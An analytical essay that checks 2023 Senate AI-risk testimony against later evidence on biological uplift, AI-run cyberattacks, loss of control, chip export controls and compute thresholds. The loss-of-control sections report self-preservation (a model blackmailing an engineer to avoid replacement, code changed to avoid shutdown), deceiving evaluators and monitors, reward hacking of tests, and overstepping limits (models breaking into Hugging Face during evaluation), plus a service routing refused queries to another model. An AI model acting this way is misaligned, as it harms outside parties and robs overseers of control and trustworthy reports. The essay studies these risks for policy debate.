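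Newer tests are harder, partly because the older ones are no longer useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing test questions are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. On 111 problems from LatchBio, the best of 22 combinations of model and software passed about half, and the average was 37.6%. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

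Amodei's phrase "all the missing pieces" was therefore too strong, at least on the public evidence. But he correctly predicted roughly when models would go from occasionally giving expert answers to matching or beating experts on many written tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical help comes from a randomised controlled trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody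 taught them how to do the tasks, and the models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

Other results were a little more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through most procedures before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues combined the data in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success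 less likely) to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. People who knew the field expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than it did, whereas forecasts about software underestimated AI.

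Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, and some of the evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. The AI users also became less likely to believe that the models were helping them between the second week and the eighth.

But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat records and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them together. Only 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original analysis implied about half that success rate, which suggested that poor lab technique was to blame. It had counted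 all 56 people who requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

That 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, choosing the pieces is a purely mental task, which AI should be good at. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

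Many of these more worried assessments come from SecureBio, whose staff worked on the classroom exercise, the computer-based trial and the reanalysis. On the other side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial but had no authority over its design. Neither connection discredits the work, but repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old one. According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At that pace, newer models will have replaced the tested ones by the time each result is available.

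The newest human trial does not fill the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was too small to support that conclusion, and one unusual participant had a large effect on the results. Comparing two models is a sensible way to test whether releasing another one adds to the danger, but it can't show whether either model helps novices more than the internet does. The trial also involved no laboratory work.

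Amodei's forecast had thus not yet come true for novices in the laboratory in mid-2025, near the start of the period he gave. It is still unclear whether it holds for the models of late 2026, but the evidence from the chat records points towards more uplift.

### Attempts and attacks

There is no publicly known biological attack in which AI supplied the missing expertise. This is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast than it seems, because he was forecasting what AI would be able to help people do, not that an attack would occur. Biological attacks were also very rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if the risk had risen considerably. Safeguards may also have stopped some attempts.

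In its 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support weapons development, including research on making viruses more harmful. All the users were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats.

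The safeguards also had mixed results in these cases. Because of the filters, one researcher ended up using Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case the filters blocked the requests, and the operators of a resale service then arranged to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Two projects on toxins and venoms went ahead largely unhindered, because the filters target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

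Amodei warned that many more people would gain the ability to attack, but these cases involve specialists who already had training and laboratories. AI may give specialists a smaller relative improvement than novices, yet even a small one could matter more because specialists are much closer to being able to do harm. The large trials have tested novices, so there is very little public evidence on how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

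It is also unclear how far success in a laboratory trial translates into danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely an outbreak caused by people would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought the chance would be twice as high in that case. This is a judgement, but a doubling would be a serious increase in a risk of this size. It is still much less than a fivefold increase, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

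### Cyberattacks

Amodei gave a parallel warning about cyberattacks, and this one has come true. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and in most of the operations AI carried out or coordinated the attack. A political activist, several criminals and a suspected Russian spy each ran campaigns against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. People still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Still, they involve less skilled people doing what once took experts, which is what Amodei feared in biology. This most likely happened first with computers because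 a cyberattack takes place entirely in software. An AI agent can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again, and nobody has to learn to handle living cells.

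## Loss of control: why the witnesses thought it possible

Besides deliberate harm, like that intended by the hackers in Anthropic's report, Bengio and Russell worried about unintended harm from an AI system that people can no longer stop. Amodei took this danger seriously but said little about how it would happen, so the reasoning comes almost entirely from the two professors.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A trading program that loses a firm's money for an hour before staff unplug it would rank low on both. The witnesses were thinking of cases where the harm would be very severe and very hard to interrupt.

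Neither argument depends on the machine being conscious or disliking people. Russell wrote that films mislead the public on this point, and that the problem is the machine's competence. Someone who loses to a chess program loses because the program plays better. He also quoted Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, who predicted in 1951 that at some stage people should expect machines "to take control". Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival.

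### Bengio's comparison with a contract

Bengio began by distinguishing a system's goal from its skill at achieving it. He compared this to a contract between two companies, which sets out what Company A wants but is separate from Company B's skill at providing it. In AI, the goal is often easier to change than the skill. A user can get a model that summarises reports to write disinformation just by changing the instructions.

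The next step in the argument is that nobody can write the goal down completely. Suppose A pays B a fee for every parcel that B delivers within a day (the parcels are an invented example). B can leave parcels in the rain and still collect its fees. B knows that A wants them dry, but the contract gives B no reason to keep them dry. A could add a clause about rain, but it can't list every circumstance in advance. Bengio reminded the senators that work on this problem won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics, and that lawmakers know it from companies that obey the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. In AI it is called the alignment problem, and he wrote that it was unsolved.

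The third step concerns shutdown. If A cancels the contract, B's fees stop, so B has a reason to make itself hard to replace even though no clause mentions B's survival. Bengio argued that an AI system might likewise work out that it can't reach its goal if someone turns it off. It would then be in conflict with anyone who tried to, even if it had no survival instinct. Russell has long used the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it once someone has switched it off.

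Besides a badly written goal, this step requires a system that can represent, in some form, the fact that people can switch it off, and that can plan around them. A program that translates one sentence and stops has neither capacity. The argument therefore applies mainly to capable systems with long or open-ended tasks, which were rare in 2023. Amodei told the senators that AutoGPT, a project that turned a chatbot into an agent, was "not particularly effective" yet but might be "a taste of the future".

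Finally, Bengio argued that people can't rely on fixing a goal as its faults appear. A can add its clause about rain after the first parcels get wet, and that works as long as A survives each mistake. But people tend to close loopholes only after something has gone wrong, and a powerful enough system might do irreparable harm the first time. Bengio thought there might be only a few chances to get alignment right for superhuman AI.

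The comparison is most useful for explaining why goals are always incomplete. It describes conflict less well, because B wanted profit before it signed anything, whereas an AI system has no interests before its training. On the other hand, courts, B's competitors and the ordinary decency of B's employees all protect A, while an AI system that could outwit its overseers might face no such restraints.

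Bengio's examples of misalignment in 2023 were a chatbot that insults a user and a vision system that is worse at recognising Black people's faces. These examples show that developers don't always get what they intended, but not that a system can pursue the wrong goal strategically, which the steps about shutdown and patching require.

Developers have also partly changed the problem by training chatbots on examples and human rankings instead of trying to write out a complete goal. Today's chatbots usually handle vague requests sensibly. But training favours whatever scores well, and a scoring system, like an incomplete contract, leaves out some of what its designers want.

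### From misaligned goals to major harm

Loss of control was the third of three scenarios in Bengio's testimony. In the first, someone deliberately uses AI as a weapon. In the second, an AI tool causes unintended harm, as when a loan program trained on biased data turns down people of colour, or officers in a nuclear crisis follow a computer's faulty recommendation. He thought loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

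He also addressed the common question of how a piece of code could hurt anyone. He asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He thought it would be hard to rule out that such an AI could copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud, pay people to do things for it, or design a biological weapon.

That puts the burden of proof on whoever builds the system, which is a reasonable standard for a dangerous product, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. The argument also relies heavily on assuming that the system is "superhuman", because a system better than every human expert at hacking and persuasion could do most of the things on the list almost by definition. Bengio acknowledged that the most extreme risks were very uncertain, and wrote that he leaned towards prudence because so much was at stake.

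### King Midas and the social media feed

Russell's first argument is close to Bengio's. For most of AI's history, researchers have built machines that pursue objectives supplied by people. People can supply the wrong objective, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and his food turned to gold too. A more intelligent system with a wrong objective could also deceive people, gather resources and prevent them from interfering, because doing so would help it achieve almost any objective.

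Russell's real-life example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies train it to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform. It can do this by finding things a user already likes, or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought it did the second. He reasoned that people with extreme views are more predictable, so the public would become more polarised, although nobody at the companies had chosen that.

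Russell sounded more certain in his opening statement than in one part of his written testimony. There, he wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that the software manipulates people, and he based the link with extreme views on "common sense". He added that nobody outside the companies could run the large experiments needed to test it. He told Senator Klobuchar that he had negotiated with one large platform for three years before it backed out. But in his opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he stated as fact that the algorithms had learned to meet their objective "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies".

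Russell had shown that such an objective can reward manipulation, and he inferred that it had polarised real societies. Two days after the hearing, *Science* published an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in polarisation. This result makes Russell's main real-world example of the King Midas problem much less certain than the senators heard. It doesn't refute him, because he was describing a slow process that affects whole populations, and three months may be too short to undo it.

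### Goals learned by imitation

Russell's second argument is more original, and it applies only to systems that learn from human text. A language model learns to imitate how people choose words, and nobody gives it an objective such as wealth or marriage. But people usually choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect a model to pick up these purposes as "modes", much as a model trained on several languages learns a separate mode for each. Something in a conversation could then activate a mode, and the model would choose its words to achieve that purpose.

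A model's goals could be inconsistent. It might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Russell worried about a model pursuing human goals on its own behalf, because he thought almost any personal goal would be a problem in a machine. He did not object to a model pursuing human goals on people's behalf.

His evidence was a conversation from February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. The chatbot said that it loved Roose and that he did not love his wife. He tried changing the subject to topics such as garden rakes and programming languages, but for pages the replies kept returning to love. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

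The transcript shows that a model can stick to one theme against the user's wishes, and that its developers had not foreseen this. Russell inferred that the model was pursuing a goal. A simpler explanation is that the conversation had already become a story about a lovesick machine, and the model continued it, with each passage making another like it more likely. A model that changed its approach when the first one failed, or pursued the same end in separate conversations, would be better evidence of a goal.

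Russell acknowledged in writing that nobody knew what objectives the models had, or whether they had any. He wrote that they "may" absorb human goals. At the hearing he said "probably" instead, but gave no further evidence.

The two arguments call for different remedies. Developers can try to fix a wrongly specified objective by specifying a better one, but that may not be enough if models absorb goals from human writing, because the unwanted goals come with the training data. Russell saw no obvious solution except to give up on language models in their present form as a route to general-purpose AI, and he didn't expect companies to do that.

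### Four conditions, applied to a break-in

Bengio wrote that an AI system can cause major harm only under certain conditions, which he grouped into four factors that he wanted governments to act on. A later case shows how these factors fit together. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "even more capable". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

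| Condition | What it covers | The models in OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or alter the system, and what rules they must follow | OpenAI was running the evaluation, and one model was unreleased |
| Misalignment | Whether the system acts as its operators intend | They broke into an outside company |
| Intellectual power | How well it can understand the world and make plans | Enough to break in without human direction |
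| Scope of action | What it can affect, directly or through people | They could reach another company's computers |

Limiting access did not prevent the break-in, because nobody with access was trying to do harm. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) concluded that what happens inside these companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them". The scope of the model's actions was probably the easiest condition to change. Bengio had proposed limiting what highly capable systems can do through the internet, and a model can't break into an outside company's computers if it has no way to reach them.

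The incident was mild by the standards of the *Playbook*, since it involved one company and people were still in charge afterwards. It is good evidence that a model can act far outside its task, but not that a model will resist being switched off.

Bengio told the senators that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He referred to his "calculations" but did not present them. A reduction that large could come from smaller reductions in the probability of each of his four conditions. If all four are necessary and independent, their probabilities multiply, so making each about 3.2 times less likely would reduce the overall risk by a factor of about 100.

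But the conditions are not independent. A system that is good at breaking into computers can widen its own scope of action, and one that is good at persuading people can get them to act for it. Limits on scope may therefore become less reliable as intellectual power grows, and the real reduction could be much less than 100-fold. Bengio did not claim that regulation would eliminate the risk, which is why he wanted research on defences.

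### "Science fiction, not reality"

Seven weeks later, on 12 September 2023, the subcommittee heard a direct objection from William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, who testified that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, he argued that AI is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and that it can't do any harm if nobody connects the output to something dangerous. He concluded that people will always decide how much power to give it.

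Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally then clarified that he had meant AI that gets out of control, not autonomous AI, which already existed in self-driving vehicles. He proposed preventing loss of control by keeping a person between the model and any action that could do grievous harm.

This argument is about Bengio's fourth condition, scope of action. It is sound advice but has been a poor prediction. Companies have since connected models to computers, the internet and each other, because an agent that has to wait for a person at every step is much less useful. The harm at Hugging Face came from a test, not from the kinds of system Dally wanted people to watch, such as a power grid or an aeroplane. A person in the loop is also weak protection if the model can mislead that person or if the person approves whatever the computer recommends, as in Bengio's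 nuclear example.

Dally's other testimony made his position harder to defend. He told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", that anyone could send AI software anywhere in the world, and that no country controlled a chokepoint. If so, careful developers can keep people in the loop for their own systems, but nobody can ensure that everyone else does. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in keeping regulation light, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

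Bengio's fellow laureate Yann LeCun disagreed with him more fundamentally, and the two argued opposite sides of a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. LeCun has long argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine will not have it unless someone builds it in. He thinks engineers can give AI systems objectives that include safety limits and improve those limits over time, as they improved the safety of jet engines. By Bengio's account, the two agreed on when human-level AI might arrive, so a longer timeline does not explain why LeCun was less worried.

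The first half of LeCun's argument doesn't answer Bengio's, in which an AI needs no desire to dominate and tries to stay switched on only as a means to some other goal. The second half is stronger. Safety limits are still incomplete contracts, but engineers can improve them if early failures are small enough to learn from. LeCun and Bengio differ mainly on whether early failures will be that small. The Hugging Face break-in is some support for LeCun here, because it was a serious warning that came before any catastrophe. It would be stronger support if the developers had clearly fixed the cause.

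Russell wrote that nobody knew how to write a safety rule that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose development could lead to one. He argued that continuing towards AGI with such weak technical understanding was likely to create unacceptable risk. This judgement rests more on ignorance of how the models work than on knowledge of how they would fail, and a sceptic could fairly ask how he knew there was a danger if he couldn't say which systems posed it. Still, this is a normal way to reason in engineering, where a builder has to show that a bridge is safe even if nobody else can show where it would break.

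Russell's group found that an average player could defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using a legal but unusual style of play. People might be able to defeat a dangerous AI system by finding similar weaknesses. But the result is not very reassuring, because it also means a system can perform superbly in every ordinary test and then fail in a situation nobody thought to try.

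### Deception and resistance in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Bengio and Russell had to argue mostly from theory. Since then researchers have seen some of the behaviour the theory predicts, mostly in tests.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described one such test. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting replacement, so the figure does not indicate how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

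The result fits Bengio's argument, since replacement would have stopped the model from doing its job. It fits Russell's second argument equally well, because human fiction is full of characters who use a secret to save themselves, and of machines that refuse to be turned off. The test can't show which explanation is correct. The right remedy depends on the answer, but the harm to a blackmailed engineer would be the same either way.

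In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), one of the researchers explains that models in research settings have deceived evaluators, manipulated operators and changed code to avoid shutdown. Some of this behaviour has also appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. She describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight, in which a model may first withhold information, then mislead people and then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. This would be harder to notice than the sudden conflict over an off switch that Bengio described. But these examples don't show that any one model goes through all the stages.

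The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts that Bengio chairs, was more cautious in its February 2026 edition. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it treats loss of control as something that may happen if systems develop abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Because of that condition, deception in a test is a warning sign but not yet a loss of control. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that models can alter their behaviour depending on whether they are in a test or in real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe. The same ability also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model may treat an artificial scenario as fiction.

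In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests these models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control", and some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mills also reports that the models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so these problems have arisen before the superhuman stage that most worried Bengio.

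The sources were anonymous, and the article contains no test results that an outsider could check. Their agreement is still significant because they have direct knowledge, and many of them presumably stand to gain if their companies release more products. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Mills identifies reinforcement learning as one cause. As models become more capable, they get better at earning rewards in ways their developers did not intend, including by bypassing safety measures. METR saw a milder form of this in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its tests. In 2023, Bengio had asked for strict rules or even bans on advanced systems built with methods known to risk giving them goals of their own, such as reinforcement learning. He wanted the restrictions to last until there was clear evidence of safety. Developers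 instead made reinforcement learning central to their progress in programming and mathematics.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that warning, since one of the models responsible had never been released.

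## Controls on chips and computing hardware

Amodei's first recommendation relied on the fact that every AI system described so far runs on chips that very few companies can make. He wrote that the United States should secure three parts of the AI supply chain: the machines that make chips, the chips, and trained models, which a company can lose through theft or careless release. He told Hawley that these parts had "substantially more bottlenecks" than software.

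### Why hardware is easier to control than software

The narrowest bottleneck is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI. These chips also need specialized memory, which is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

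Software has no such bottleneck, because anyone can copy a program at almost no cost, while a factory for high-end chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Russell wrote that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible".

No single country controls the whole supply chain, but the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan hold several chokepoints between them. Dally's claim that nobody held one is fair only if it means the United States alone. The Dutch government, at American urging, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but such controls last only while the allies agree on them.

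Amodei was largely endorsing an existing policy. The Biden administration had required licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China since October 2022.

### Hawley's questions about Taiwan

When Amodei talked about how to "secure" the chip supply chain, he mostly meant keeping chips from getting out, while Hawley was more worried about keeping them coming in. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hawley asked whether Congress should limit or ban components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", about whether American products end up in the wrong places.

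Hawley then asked what would happen to AI production if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei replied that a very large fraction of the chips pass through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said that if the invasion happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". He said he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories in that event, so China would not simply take them over. Hawley said this was the best case, and called for the United States to decouple its supply chain from China's.

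The two concerns are more closely connected than the exchange suggests, because the American lead in AI depends on chips made in Taiwan, which China claims. Export controls couldn't protect that lead if TSMC's factories stopped. American companies could keep using the chips they had but would lose most of their supply of new ones, while China would still have its own, less advanced factories.

Amodei later returned to the subject. He expected the dangers to arrive in two to three years, but he thought new American chip factories would take about five to seven, until mid-2028 to mid-2030. He concluded that the United States had to build faster. That follows if the worry is losing Taiwan, but it does little about the danger he had emphasised most, that AI could help someone make a pathogen, because a model trained on chips made in Arizona could help just as much.

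His estimate for the factories was reasonable. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Intel cancelled the German factory that Russell mentioned to Hawley.

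The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2022 and that the United States had none. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to rise to 28%. Even if that forecast is right, Taiwan will still be the largest producer well after the period Amodei was worried about.

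### Export rules from 2022 to 2026

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since the hearing. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing chips for China that stayed just within its limits, and the government tightened those limits in October 2023. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped sales of a later China-only chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

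That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials would now review license applications for this class of chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

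The government also tried to close two loopholes. One let Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department told exporters they needed a licence to sell to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. The requirement had existed since November 2023, so the guidance mainly clarified it.

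The other loophole was that a Chinese developer could rent chips in, say, Malaysia and train a model on them without importing any. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop this. The administration then issued a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that its purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

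Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be diverted from there, although many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

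By then Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the United States had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In less than a year, the United States had relaxed its controls on sales to China and then restricted Chinese customers in other countries.

### Whether the controls slowed China

DeepSeek-V3, the best-known evidence against the controls, is better evidence that the first limits were too loose than that limits cannot work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in December 2024. It was competitive with leading American models, and DeepSeek reported training it on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule, and the chip could legally be exported to China until the limits changed in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that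 the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

Chinese companies have also worked hard to get restricted chips, which suggests that domestic ones were not good enough. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. These figures come from one firm, but if they are roughly right, the earlier controls let many chips through and the new one is having an effect.

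In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) makes the main economic argument against the controls, which is that they may have given Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, something government subsidies could not do. If so, the controls slow China now but make it less dependent on American chips later. How soon that happens depends largely on lithography. Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, at greater cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

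The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls, particularly since Russell and others thought China was already behind in 2023. The evidence suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but they did not stop those developers from staying close behind.

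### Amodei's "breathing room"

Amodei said he wanted a lead because it would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without falling behind its adversaries.

Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on whether the standards delay releases or slow development itself. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead. If tests delay every release by three months, the lead drops to nine months and stays there. But if the standards slow development by 25%, American companies lose three months every year, and the lead is gone in four years. Amodei thought rigorous standards might slow development substantially, so his proposal could eliminate the lead.

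Amodei's argument that a lead over China would make testing possible is a sound reply to people who say that regulation would hand AI to China, but it gives no reason to expect that export controls will lead to regulation. American companies still compete with each other however far behind China is, and a government can use the time to get further ahead. More than three years after the hearing, no federal law requires the tests Amodei wanted.

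### Registering large training runs

Export controls don't apply to domestic developers. Bengio proposed that developers register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Russell also wanted governments to license AI providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be a heavy burden, since around 50,000 new restaurants open in America each year even though each needs about ten kinds of permit.

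Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might reach 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips running for 90 days. A project of that size is hard to hide, and the regulator hears of it before the model is finished.

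A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter as many, 2.5 × 10²⁵, in two years. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, a developer could then train an equally capable model without having to register it.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that the compute needed for a given capability can fall even faster. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and was less capable on most tests. At Amodei's rate, the compute needed would have fallen only to about 30% of GPT-4's in that time.

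Lowering the threshold every year would solve that problem, but more and more developers could afford to cross it. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, when GPT-4 had been the first only two years before. A regulator therefore has to decide whether registration is meant to follow the most advanced models or to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. A single threshold can't do both, because it should rise as the field grows for the first purpose and fall as algorithms improve for the second.

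Governments have adopted several thresholds since the hearing.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duty above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US export rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Get a licence to export unpublished weights | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
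| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information; report critical incidents | In effect since January 2026 |

The European rule is the closest to Bengio's proposal, and it partly addresses the problem that capable models can be trained with less compute over time. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The lower American threshold for biology also made sense, since a small specialised model might be dangerous in that field. However, DeepSeek-V3 was below every general threshold in the table.

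Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. And developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's ability with much less compute. A threshold is still an easy way for a regulator to decide which developers to look at first, but it doesn't reliably identify which models are safe.

### Machines that run only what they can check

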